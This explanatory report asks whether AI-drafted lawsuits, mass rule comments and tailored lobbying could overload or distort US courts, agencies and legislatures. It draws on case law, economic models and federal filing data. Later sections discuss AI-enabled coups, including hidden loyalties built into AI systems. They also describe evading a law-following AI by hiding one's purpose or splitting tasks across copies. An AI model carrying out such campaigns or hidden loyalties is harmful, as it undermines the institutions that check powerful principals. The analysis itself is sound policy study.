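# Whether AI-driven litigation, lobbying and persuasion could overwhelm courts, agencies and legislatures

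## The claim, and how courts, agencies and legislatures receive submissions

Courts, regulatory agencies and legislatures base many of their decisions on what people send them, including complaints and motions, comments on draft rules, letters and lobbyists' briefings. Producing this material used to take skilled labour, and the expense limited how much was sent. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write it for very little money. Some researchers and commentators therefore fear that people or firms with highly capable AI could overwhelm public institutions with more filings and comments, more precise lobbying and more persuasive arguments.

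Suppose a manufacturer wants to keep selling a solvent that a regulator plans to restrict. Its AI system drafts a separate lawsuit against each of sixty towns that have already banned the solvent, and every town has to hire a lawyer. The system also writes four thousand comments on the regulator's draft rule, each raising a different technical objection. For each member of the relevant legislative committee, it prepares a different case for delay based on the member's voting record and the jobs in their district. When a company representative calls an agency official, the system follows the conversation and suggests the argument most likely to persuade her, based on all her public statements. Companies sued, commented, lobbied and telephoned officials long before AI, but AI makes these activities cheaper, so one company can do more of them and tailor each approach more closely to its target.

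The *principal* is the person or organisation whose instructions an AI system carries out, here the manufacturer. *Obedient AI* reliably does what its principal asks, whatever the effect on others. *Overload* occurs when more submissions arrive than an institution can process properly. *Distortion* occurs when the resources behind submissions, rather than their merits or genuine public opinion, sway a decision. Either problem can occur without the other, but overload tends to lead to distortion, because an official short of time relies on whichever brief is best prepared.

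In *dispersed use*, many people each use AI for their own case or comment without coordinating, like tenants who ask a chatbot to help them answer an eviction suit. In *concentrated use*, one principal uses AI to produce many submissions or a sustained campaign. The claim describes a danger from concentrated use, and the solvent campaign is an example of such use. Dispersed use can also overload a court, but no one directs it, and much of it consists of people getting a hearing they could not afford before. Most of the evidence so far concerns dispersed use, so it is only indirect evidence for the claim.

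### Why obedience does not remove the danger

Much AI safety work is about making an AI system do what its developers or users want. In the solvent example, the system already does this. The harm comes from what the manufacturer wants, not from a malfunction or a goal of the system's own. Societies rely mainly on judges, regulators and legislators to check people with bad aims, and anyone who can overwhelm or steer those officials can escape that check.

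Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which helps when the harm is plain from the request, as when someone asks for a thousand invented identities to sign comments. But each task in the solvent campaign looks like ordinary legal or public affairs work, and a model that refused to draft objections to regulations would be useless to everyone with a fair objection. Lawyers and lobbyists also restrain such campaigns, though less formally, because they bill by the hour, worry about their licences and sometimes talk to journalists, but someone with obedient AI needs fewer of them.

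The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), listed social manipulation among the abilities that could give a superintelligent machine power over people and states, though he worried mainly about the machine's own goals. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, focused on human users in *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* (2023), arguing that AI could identify and target the legislators with the most leverage. Two broader arguments followed in 2025. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that institutions may serve human interests less as they come to need less human labour and participation. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a small group commanding loyal AI could seize power without the many human helpers such groups have always needed.

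### Courts

US federal courts can do little to keep a filing out. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders*, bar clerks from refusing a paper solely because its form is wrong. Fees filter out some filings. At the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, for instance, the clerk may hold back a filing until the filer pays, unless a completed application for a fee waiver comes with the case. But the fee covers the whole case, and motions within it generally cost nothing to file. Each motion adds a *docket entry*, a recorded event in the case, and a contested motion calls for a response from the other side and a ruling from a judge.

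The judge must also read generously when the author has no lawyer. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), an Illinois prisoner sued over his solitary confinement as a *self-represented* (or *pro se*) litigant, a party who acts without a lawyer. He complained, among other things, that sleeping on the cell floor with only blankets had aggravated a foot injury. The trial court dismissed his complaint for failing to state a valid claim, and the court of appeals agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding such complaints to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers", and sent the case back so that he could offer evidence. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court set a stricter standard for all complaints, but within weeks it repeated the generous rule for self-represented litigants.

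The rule exists because clumsy drafting may hide a good claim, so someone at the court has to spend time looking for one. AI can also present a hopeless claim in fluent prose with a page of citations, and the court may take longer to recognize that it has no merit than if it were clumsily written. This burden comes mostly from dispersed use. A company doesn't get the same leniency because in federal court it must appear through a lawyer, whose signature certifies that the filing has a proper purpose and a basis in law and fact. A company that wanted to flood the courts would therefore need lawyers willing to sign. This is a real constraint, although no rule limits how many AI-drafted papers one lawyer may sign in a day.

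### Agencies

Agencies have the heavier duty, because they must respond to submissions as well as read them. *Notice and comment* is the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must consider them before finalising it. The Administrative Procedure Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, requires the agency to accept "written data, views, or arguments" from interested persons, consider "the relevant matter presented", and then publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Exceptions include military matters and cases where the agency shows good cause to skip the procedure. Judges have inferred further duties from this text. As the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". The Administrative Conference of the United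 States, in *Improving the Environment for Agency Rulemaking*, observed that courts had "not infrequently" sent rules back because the agency had failed to respond adequately to comments, consider relevant factors or explain itself fully.

A small gap in an agency's response to comments can be enough for a court to suspend a rule. In *Ohio v. EPA*, in June 2024, the Supreme Court temporarily suspended a federal plan to cut ozone-forming pollution that drifts across state lines. The stay applied only to the states and companies that had asked for it, and was not a final ruling on the plan. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan*, the majority found that some comments had raised a specific concern that the Environmental Protection Agency's cost calculations might change if some states left the plan. The agency had not addressed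 this concern, so the majority thought the challengers were likely to win. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, said the majority had largely composed the objection itself, and Fortin, in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, described the comment's contribution as "a single oblique reference". Both commentaries are hostile to the decision, but an agency lawyer would still conclude from it that skimming any comment is risky.

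Submitting many objections looks promising for a principal with AI, because an extra objection takes almost no effort to write, answering it takes an expert's time, and an agency that misses one may lose its rule. But the agency has to answer only "significant" objections, and forty thousand copies of one letter raise one point and need one answer. For that reason, a *mass comment campaign*, an organised effort to have many people, or many names, submit comments on one proposal, has been more of a nuisance than a threat. Even after the nearly twenty-two million comments on net neutrality in 2017, Balla et al. concluded in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) that such comments were no crisis for regulators "at this time".

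They wrote before ChatGPT. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an early response to it, described what might change. Agencies use software to group comments with similar wording, but AI can phrase one idea in thousands of ways, so the groups no longer form. An agency also can't reject a comment because a machine wrote it, since the statute requires only that a person submit it. Brookings took some comfort from Regulations.gov, the website through which most agencies receive comments, which at the time capped automated submissions at 500 an hour. The cap protects the staff less than the website, since someone filing at that rate day and night could submit 720,000 comments in a sixty-day comment period. By comparison, Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reports that revising one number in the national standard for fine-particle pollution took three years and required processing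 700,000 comments. Caputo also thinks that agencies could use AI to get through masses of comments, so submitters need not be the only ones to gain capacity.

### Legislatures

Legislators have no formal duty to answer submissions. The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution does not require policymakers to listen or respond to what the public sends them. No court will strike down a statute because a congressional office left thousands of emails unopened. Overload is therefore a weaker legal threat to legislatures than to courts and agencies, though letters from real constituents may well go unread.

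Distortion is the greater worry for legislatures. Agencies are meant to read comments for information rather than to count supporters, but legislators have strong reason to count them, and the mail is one way to do so. This makes legislators the natural target of *astroturfing*, i.e. making a paid or organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. Private lobbying is also harder to rebut than a court brief, which the other side reads and can answer. US law makes many paid lobbyists register and report their clients, issues and spending, but they need not publish what they said, so a legislator may hear an argument tailored to them and never hear the reply.

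### The right to petition

US law leaves little room to forbid any of this. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and the *Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, shields people from liability for using that right. The First Amendment Encyclopedia gives the example of a would-be monopolist, who would be liable under antitrust law for setting up a price-fixing cartel but not for lobbying for a statute that fixed the same prices. In *Noerr* itself, railroads were immune even though they had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would cripple the trucking business.

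The doctrine has an exception for shams, which grew out of conduct much like concentrated use but without computers. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), a group of trucking firms were accused of opposing nearly all of their competitors' applications for operating rights, regardless of the merits, and funding this from a joint fund that each firm paid into monthly in proportion to its income. The Court confirmed that the right to petition extends to agencies and courts. But it added that "a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims" can amount to an abuse that loses protection, and it let the case go to trial.

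Later decisions made the exception narrow. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), a lawsuit is a sham only if the litigant had an unlawful motive and the suit is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it. Judges may consider motive only after finding the suit baseless. In the Ninth Circuit's *Relevant Group, LLC v. Nourmand* (2024), a hotel developer accused a rival of using California's environmental law to obstruct its projects and extort money. The court declined to review the evidence of improper purpose because the rival's challenges were not baseless. The Ninth Circuit applies a looser test to a *series* of suits brought without regard to merit, but it is unclear how many suits make a series. JD Supra's *Alleged CEQA Abuse not Actionable under RICO Says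 Ninth Circuit* recounts that earlier cases had found two too few and twenty-nine enough, and that the judges in *Relevant Group* accepted that four was closer to two.

The First Circuit's *Puerto Rico Telephone Company, Inc. v. San Juan Cable LLC* (2017) comes closest to the worry about flooding. A cable company had petitioned regulators, officials and courts to keep a competitor out of its market. The judges assumed that it had filed twenty-four petitions and lost them all, but that each was objectively reasonable, because the competitor had not argued otherwise on appeal. They held the company immune, reasoning that a larger number of reasonable petitions makes it more likely that a firm has chosen its cases with some care. Two of the three judges wrote separately to leave open whether a monopolist might be liable for a series of filings so costly that a newcomer gives up, even if none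 of them is baseless. Other appeals courts are more receptive to that idea, though the First Circuit found none that had upheld liability without at least one frivolous petition. Patel (2024) wants the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement by having judges evaluate patterns of lawsuits as a whole.

This body of law sorts petitions largely by whether they are baseless. Capable AI systems are good at finding an arguable point, so the exception will catch a smaller share of their filings as they improve. The inference that a petitioner chose its filings carefully also depends on lawyers being expensive. Twenty-four reasonable petitions are some evidence of restraint when each takes weeks of a lawyer's time, but very little if a machine can draft them overnight.

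Immunity protects the petitioner from being sued over the petition, but judges can still dismiss weak cases, punish abusive filings and restrict people who keep filing them. Immunity doesn't cover fraud on a court, even though the law tolerates a good deal of misrepresentation in political campaigns. Knowingly false statements in comments may also break federal law, although Brookings knew of no prosecution. A careful principal would avoid all of this conduct, and most of the solvent campaign would be lawful.

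### A comparison with England

In England, the loser of a civil case normally pays the winner's legal costs, whereas in the United States each side usually bears its own, so a campaign of losing lawsuits is much more expensive to run in England. English judges can also make civil restraint orders, which stop a person who keeps bringing hopeless claims from filing more without permission. English law has no general equivalent of notice and comment. When a public body does consult, it must conscientiously take the responses into account, a rule that dates from the *Gunning* case of 1985 and that the UK Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. The body need not reply to each significant point, so a court is less likely to strike down a policy because the body overlooked one. The costs rule looks like the strongest of these deterrents, but it deters wealthy principals least. Restraint orders depend on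 claims that are "totally without merit", so well-drafted filings can avoid them, much as they can avoid the American sham exception.

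## The theoretical case: backlogs, contests and information overload

The argument that AI could overwhelm public institutions rests on four premises:

1. A submission costs its sender almost nothing.
2. The institution has to process what it receives.
3. Its capacity for doing so is fixed.
4. Nothing prices or punishes excess.

If all four premises held, senders would have no reason to stop and the institution could not cope. But none of them is wholly true, and the argument fails at a different point for courts, for agencies and for legislatures.

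### How far the premises hold

Drafting has become cheap. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, cites a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, spotted legal issues in contracts about as accurately as junior lawyers. A lawyer's review cost $74.26 on average, and the model's cost 25 cents. But someone suing without a lawyer still has to deliver the papers to the other side, answer motions and attend hearings, and a company has to find a lawyer willing to sign its filings. A comment on a draft rule takes little besides drafting, so the premise fits comments much better than lawsuits.

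Courts and agencies, unlike legislatures, have a duty to process what they receive. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, note that federal courts cannot turn cases away wholesale. Bernstein, Staszewski and Wagner, in *Sidelining the Public*, conclude that agencies have stricter rules and stronger incentives for engaging the public than Congress does. Those are strengths, but they also leave agencies more exposed to a flood of submissions. Judges created much of the agencies' duty, however, and could loosen it. Bagley, in *The Procedure Fetish*, argues that strict procedure does less to keep agencies legitimate and independent than administrative lawyers believe, and that the belief itself does harm. If he is right, courts could excuse agencies from answering marginal objections without losing much.

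Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and it has added few for decades, but courts' capacity can still grow if judges get through more work with better tools. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) describes how courts in Brazil, China and the United States are bringing AI into judging, case management and dealings with the public. Judges can also get through more work by doing it less carefully. Arbel cites research by the legal scholar Bert Huang, who found that a surge of administrative cases can lead appeals judges to scrutinise civil appeals more lightly. A court in that position might show no backlog, so someone looking only at its case statistics would miss the overload.

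Courts have some ways to discourage excessive filings, since they charge $405 to open a federal civil case and can sanction abusive filers. Agencies have almost none. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, notes that appeals courts limit the pages, margins and even font size of briefs, while agencies accept comments of any length and must do all the work of reading them. The overload argument is therefore strongest for agencies, provided the comments raise points significant enough to need answers.

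### When a lawsuit is worth filing

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the choice facing a person with a legal problem, who can hire a lawyer, sue alone or let the matter drop. Suing alone beats dropping it when

*pv* ≥ (1 − *a*)*d*

where *p* is the chance of winning alone, *v* is what a win would be worth, *d* is the cost of drafting (including the person's own time) and *a* is the share of that cost that AI removes.

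Suppose a worker has a 5 percent chance of winning $20,000 from a former employer. Her expected winnings are $1,000, so a drafting cost of $2,000 deters her. If AI cuts that cost by 60 percent, to $800, she sues. The $405 filing fee, which the model omits, raises her total to $1,205 and deters her again, unless the court waives the fee because she cannot afford it. At these odds, the fee stops claims for between $16,000 and $24,100 and makes no difference to smaller or larger ones.

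The model also shows where the new cases come from. Suppose a lawyer would charge $12,000 and raise the chance of winning to 25 percent. Leaving the filing fee aside, suing alone without AI is the best choice only for claims worth between $40,000 and $50,000. With AI, it is the best choice for claims worth between $16,000 and $56,000. Some of the people added to this range would otherwise have hired a lawyer, but most would not have sued, so their cases are additional work for the court.

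Thompson (2024) argues in *AI and the law* that cheaper litigation also makes disputes harder to settle. Suppose a plaintiff with a $100,000 claim thinks she has a 60 percent chance of winning, while the defendant puts her chance at 40 percent. If a trial costs each side $20,000, she will accept anything above $40,000 and he will pay up to $60,000, so they can settle. If AI cuts each side's costs to $5,000, she will accept no less than $55,000 and he will pay no more than $45,000, so they go to trial. The result also holds under England's rule that the loser pays both sides' costs, although for this pair the room for a deal would shrink only four-fifths as much. Thompson expects AI to partly offset this effect by helping people write fuller contracts that leave less to fight over. He predicts that litigation will rise most clearly over accidents between strangers, because they involve no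 contract.

The reasoning above applies to dispersed use. A principal running a campaign has different incentives, because it may profit from a lawsuit it expects to lose. The solvent manufacturer in the previous section, for example, gains from every month a town spends in court instead of enforcing its ban, and the federal filing fees for sixty suits would total only $24,300.

Thompson considers one version of this problem, the nuisance suit, in which a plaintiff with no case hopes the defendant will settle. The defendant can't tell whether the claim has merit, so it will pay up to the cost of defending it. Such suits are therefore profitable when filing costs less than defending, and AI makes them more common only if it cuts the cost of filing faster than the cost of defence. A town with a good AI system of its own would be a poorer target. But in Thompson's model the nuisance plaintiff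 gives up as soon as the defendant fights back, whereas a manufacturer that wants delay would carry on.

### How a backlog grows

A court can develop a long queue well before filings exceed its capacity. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random and one judge takes them in order, spending a random amount of time on each. Let *r* be arrivals divided by capacity. Over the long run, the backlog must grow from *n* cases to *n* + 1 as often as it shrinks back, so each backlog size is *r* times as likely as the size just below it. The chance of finding exactly *n* cases is then (1 − *r*)*r*ⁿ, and the average number present, including the one before the judge, is *r*/(1 − *r*).

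A court working at 80 percent of capacity has 4 pending cases on average. At 95 percent it has 19, and at 99 percent it has 99. Going from 80 to 95 percent takes 19 percent more filings but makes the backlog nearly five times as long. This happens because a judge who is almost always busy has few quiet days to catch up after a bad week. Longer cases have the same effect as more cases. If filings at the court working at 80 percent stay the same but each case takes a fifth more of the judge's time, the court's load rises to 96 percent and its backlog to 24 cases.

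By the same arithmetic, a modest increase in capacity can greatly reduce a backlog. If a court running at 99 percent of capacity gains a tenth more, perhaps from software that sorts filings and drafts routine orders, its load drops to 90 percent and its average backlog falls from 99 cases to 9.

These figures assume that arrivals and capacity stay steady on average, that nobody settles or gives up because of the wait, and that the judge neither hurries nor deals with easy cases first. The formula also applies only below full capacity, since above it the backlog grows without limit. Real courts have several judges, dismiss some cases quickly and lose many others to settlement, so the figures are not forecasts. The steep rise near full capacity holds more generally, so the same growth in filings could affect two courts very differently if one was already close to capacity. The effect on the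 queue is the same whether the filings come from a thousand people or one company.

Comments on a proposed rule arrive in one batch before a deadline, so multiplying the number of objections by the time each one takes describes the agency's workload better than a queue does. If an expert needed two hours to assess and answer each of the solvent manufacturer's four thousand objections, the work would take 8,000 hours, or about four years for one person working full time.

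### Lawsuits and lobbying as contests

Litigants and lobbyists choose how much to file partly by looking at what their opponents file. The standard model of such a contest comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Two sides, A and B, each want a decision worth *V*. A makes *x* filings at a cost of *a* each, and B makes *y* filings at a cost of *b* each. A's chance of winning is its share of all the filings, *x*/(*x* + *y*), so its expected profit is

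*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *ax*.

A goes on filing until one more filing would add no more to its expected winnings than it costs, and B does the same. In symbols,

*Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = *a* and *Vx*/(*x* + *y*)² = *b*.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *x*/*y* = *b*/*a*, so if one side's filings cost a tenth as much as the other's, it makes ten times as many. A's chance of winning is therefore *b*/(*a* + *b*). Adding the equations gives the total number of filings, *V*/(*a* + *b*). The table shows the results for a decision worth $100,000.

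| Who has AI | Cost per filing, A and B | Filings, A and B | Total filings | A's chance of winning | Spending by each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1,000 and $1,000 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 50% | $25,000 |
| Only A | $100 and $1,000 | 83 and 8 | 91 | 91% | about $8,300 |
| Both | $100 and $100 | 250 and 250 | 500 | 50% | $25,000 |

When only A has AI, the court receives less than twice as much material as before. The larger effect is on B, which cuts its filings by two-thirds because it has little hope of winning. This distorts the contest with very little overload, and a court that tracked only the volume of filings could miss it. When both sides have AI, neither gains an advantage or saves any money, but the court has ten times as much to read and knows no more about who deserves to win. Giving AI to the weaker side therefore removes the distortion but makes the overload worse.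 *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) finds a similar problem in a model of the job market for junior academic researchers, where each team that uses AI to produce more raises the standard for everyone else, until competition eliminates the gains.

The model can account for judges weighing the merits rather than counting filings. Suppose a judge gives each of B's filings ten times the weight of A's because B has the better case. With equal costs, A wins about 9 percent of the time. If A's costs then fall tenfold, its chance rises to 50 percent, because B's better case now only offsets A's lower costs. The model can also allow for diminishing returns, since the hundredth brief a judge reads adds less than the first. If influence grows only with the square root of the number of filings, a side with a tenfold cost advantage and an equally deserving case wins 76 percent of the time instead of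 91 percent. The advantage disappears only if extra filings have no effect. Page limits bring appeals courts fairly close to that, but agencies have no such limits.

### Information capture

Wagner described in 2010 how a one-sided contest of this sort works inside an agency. She uses *information capture* to mean gaining control of a regulatory decision through communications that go well beyond what is needed to make the point. The older idea of capture involves an official who can be won over, for instance with the prospect of a job in industry. Information capture also works on officials who are determined to resist, and a company can achieve it without intending to. Wagner blames *filter failure*, a phrase from the writer Clay Shirky. Most writers have a reason to cut and organise their material for readers, but administrative law gives participants almost no reason to do so.

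Rulemaking law gives companies and agencies several reasons to write at length. A company that might want to challenge a rule in court generally has to raise its objections during the comment period, and courts tend to disregard vague ones. Its lawyers therefore submit every objection they can think of, with full documentation. The Environmental Protection Agency can't predict how strictly a court will review its answers. Most judges defer to it on technical questions, but some take a "hard look" at everything, so the agency prepares for the strict ones. Even for minor rules, it typically writes more than a hundred pages of responses. For one major rule, it received more than 100,000 comments and wrote thousands of pages in response. The statute calls for only a "concise general statement", but Wagner found no case in which a court had rejected a rule because the agency's explanation was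 too long.

As the record grows, groups with little money drop out. Their donors have little interest in the details of an emissions formula, and the groups can't afford the experts needed to follow them. The agency then loses the groups that would have pointed out which of the industry's objections were padding, and only one side threatens to sue. Wagner cites the political scientist Patrick Schmidt's study of a workplace safety rule, in which the successful parties planted many possible grounds for a lawsuit in the record and used them as leverage over the agency. Agencies also have good reason to negotiate with the parties most likely to sue before publishing a draft, when the law does not generally require them to keep a public record of the talks.

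AI could weaken this mechanism as well as strengthen it. It makes long technical comments easier to write, but a small charity could also use it to search a very long record for the few pages that matter. Even if both sides have equally good AI, a court could strike down the agency's rule because the agency overlooked a single objection.

### Repeat players

Galanter's 1974 paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* divided litigants into *one-shotters*, such as an injured driver or a divorcing spouse, who rarely go to court, and *repeat players*, such as an insurance company, who go all the time. Repeat players keep specialists on hand and spread the cost over many cases. They write the contracts that are later disputed, get to know the clerks, and can risk losing now and then. They can also influence the law itself. An insurer can settle the cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fight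 those likely to produce a good one, so that over time the case law comes to favor it. A one-shotter cares only about her own case and will readily settle. Galanter assumed that courts were already too overloaded to try every case, which made settlements common and gave repeat players more choice about which cases to fight. He thought the same analysis might apply to regulators and legislatures.

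Epp's *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* separates the advantage of having resources from the advantage of being a repeat player, which this account combines. AI gives a one-shotter something like the expertise that used to require money, and in that respect dispersed use narrows the gap. But it can't give her a thousand other cases to choose from. An insurer with the same AI could search its whole portfolio for the cases, courts and arguments most likely to produce a useful precedent. This concentrated use might not increase the number of filings.

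Galanter's evidence also gives a reason not to flood the courts. The US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, appealed only about a tenth of the government's eligible losses to that court, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of its appeals, partly because the justices had learned to trust its selection. A repeat player that filed everything its AI could draft would lose that trust. Court victories may also not be the main source of advantage. *A Classic at 25*, a later reflection on Galanter's article, holds that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in social life.

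### Legal thermostats

Arbel is mainly concerned with what courts will do when filings rise. He cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved every year. Cost explains much of this, but many people also never realise that they have a legal claim. When Arbel told ChatGPT that a landlord wanted a tenant to pay for removing mould, it replied that this was typically the landlord's responsibility. A tenant could learn in a few seconds that she had been wronged, by whom, and what she might demand. Across millions of users, such answers could lead to a great many valid claims. They could also lead to bad ones, and companies that sue in bulk would benefit too. Firms that buy unpaid debts, for example, rarely sue over less than $500 because a lawsuit costs too much, and cheaper filings would lower that threshold.

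Arbel compares the likely response to a thermostat. When caseloads rise, judges and legislators tighten the rules until the load is manageable again. They can raise fees, demand more detail in complaints or require people to try other remedies first. After prisoners' lawsuits surged in the early 1990s, Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which made prisoners complete the prison's own grievance process before suing.

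This weakens the premise that nothing discourages or punishes excess, because institutions under pressure will start to do so, and it makes permanent collapse unlikely. But stricter rules would apply to everyone. Arbel cites research finding that the stricter pleading standard the Supreme Court introduced in *Twombly* had little effect on filings except those by people without lawyers. A principal with good lawyers and good AI could easily meet a stricter standard, while the worker with a 5 percent chance could not. People who could finally bring a case might find that their rights had shrunk. Arbel would rather have courts use AI to handle more cases, and he argues that they should start before a surge forces them to tighten the rules.

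### Letters as signals

An official can learn something from a letter without reading its arguments, because the sender thought it worth writing. Economists call such a letter a *costly signal*. Suppose 500 people in a district care a great deal about a bill and would each give up $50 worth of time to be heard, while another 20,000 care slightly and would give up only $1 worth. If writing a letter takes an hour, which each person values at $20, the legislator receives 500 letters, all from people who care a great deal. If a chatbot reduces the cost to ten cents, she may receive 20,500, of which only about one in forty comes from someone who feels strongly. All the letters are genuine, and people who care slightly have as much right to write as anyone, but she can no longer judge from the number of letters how strongly people feel.

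That much could happen through dispersed use alone. Concentrated use is worse, because one principal can produce thousands of letters that seem to come from individuals but reflect only its budget. If the legislator can't tell them from the rest, her safest course is to discount all of them, the 500 as well as the fakes.

The argument has limits. Petitions and form letters made mass mail easy to produce long before AI, and offices presumably already gave more weight to personal letters, so AI mainly removes the remaining difference in effort between the two. Agencies lose less than legislatures, because a good technical point is just as useful if it took no effort to write. Officials can also look for signals that still take effort, such as repeated visits in person, which a chatbot can't make. Galanter quotes a lobbyist for the women's movement who visited legislators week after week and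 told them, "The most threatening thing I can say is that we'll be back." But people who can visit that often are usually paid to do it by an employer, so a legislature that gives more weight to personal visits may hear even more from organised interests.

### More capable AI

The models above assume that judges, officials and voters keep their present roles. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if they do not. They argue that governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI does most of the work, governments will need people less. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. Companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would bring them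 more wealth. All of this could happen without a conspiracy, and even if AI systems followed instructions.

This argument makes the most popular remedy for overload, using AI to read submissions, look less safe. If AI both writes and reads the comments, an agency may keep up with any volume, yet people could lose control of the decision. Kulveit and colleagues fear that laws drafted and interpreted by AI could become too complex for people to deal with unaided, and that public consultation could lose its influence even while it formally continues. A court or agency can use AI to sort and summarise without going nearly that far, and Kulveit and colleagues do not show where the danger begins. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind, which in its account all assume, openly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose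 power.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a few people could deliberately seize power by using AI in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Leaders might staff an organisation with AI systems loyal only to themselves, hide such loyalties in systems that other people rely on, or deny everyone else access to the most powerful AI. A flood of lawsuits is very different from a coup, but in both cases AI replaces people who might have objected. Someone attempting a coup could also use AI-driven litigation and lobbying to keep courts and legislators busy, although the paper's argument does not depend on that.

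As a partial answer, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers build AI agents to refuse instructions that would break the law, as a loyal but law-abiding employee would. This would help most against coups, which are plainly illegal, and it would stop an AI system from forging signatures or lying to a regulator. It would do much less against flooding, since most of the conduct is lawful. Federal rules of procedure do forbid filings meant to harass an opponent or needlessly increase its costs, so a law-following system that knew why the manufacturer was suing sixty towns might have to refuse. But the manufacturer could hide its purpose from the system, or give each lawsuit to a separate copy that didn't know about the other fifty-nine. It would not need to hide its purpose for the four thousand comments, because no comparable rule forbids sending an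 agency sincere objections in the hope of slowing it down.

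## Court records: filings, docket activity and outcomes since 2022

Far more people now sue in US federal courts without a lawyer than before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their cases also generate more paperwork, yet the courts close them about as quickly as before. It is harder to tell how much of the rise AI caused, because household finances and federal policy also changed over the same years.

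### The rise in self-represented cases

Shah and Levy used government records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' petitions and organised mass litigation. (Fiscal 2025, for example, ran from October 2024 through September 2025.) Until 2022, the share of cases with a self-represented party stayed close to 11 percent. Between 2023 and 2025 it rose by almost half.

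| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of non-prisoner civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Nearly all the additional cases came from plaintiffs without lawyers. An average of 19,705 plaintiffs a year sued without a lawyer between 2015 and 2022, compared with 39,167 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. In all but six states, the 2025 count exceeded that of every year from 2005 to 2022, so a local cause, such as one court's new rules, is unlikely to explain the increase.

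*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million filings and counted only self-represented plaintiffs. Their share of filings averaged 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release and 16.94 percent after it, and their average number of filings per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423. The 16.94 percent figure covers almost three years, whereas Shah and Levy's 16.8 percent covers one. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, the share had reached 22.3 percent.

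Cohen-Sasson found that the share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release and by about three points a year afterwards, with no significant jump at the release itself. This pattern is consistent with people slowly taking up chatbots, but economic pressures can also build gradually.

### Simple and complex cases

Shah and Levy expected AI to matter most in cases where the main work is writing the complaint. They split 86 categories of case into "simple" and "complex" according to how often people had represented themselves before 2022. The simple group included civil rights and foreclosure, and the complex group included patents and product liability. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. They took this as a sign of AI's influence, since a chatbot can draft a foreclosure complaint but can't handle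 the years of expert evidence in a patent case.

This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the simple group consists of the categories that started with high rates of self-representation. If those rates rose by half everywhere, a category at 30 percent would gain 15 points and one at 4 percent only 2. The breakdown by Zhang and colleagues roughly fits this pattern. The share of civil rights plaintiffs suing without a lawyer rose by about half, from 26.1 to 38.5 percent. The share rose slightly more in proportion in contract cases, from 4.2 to 6.7 percent, and in labor cases, from 2.9 to 4.4 percent.

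Some categories do fit the drafting explanation. In intellectual property, the share rose only from 2.9 to 3.4 percent. In Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees already handle most claims, it fell from 6.4 to 4.0 percent. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the complaint is a one-page form. The immigration caseload, by contrast, rose from about 3,300 a year to almost 12,500, largely because detainees challenged their detention during an enforcement surge, which suggests that policy changes can increase caseloads faster than new technology does.

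The federal court in Vermont shows how quickly people can copy a method that works. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide their delayed applications. According to Shah and Levy, online groups had circulated instructions for suing in Vermont, a small court with a fast docket. One widely shared guide recommended having Microsoft Copilot write the petition and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it.

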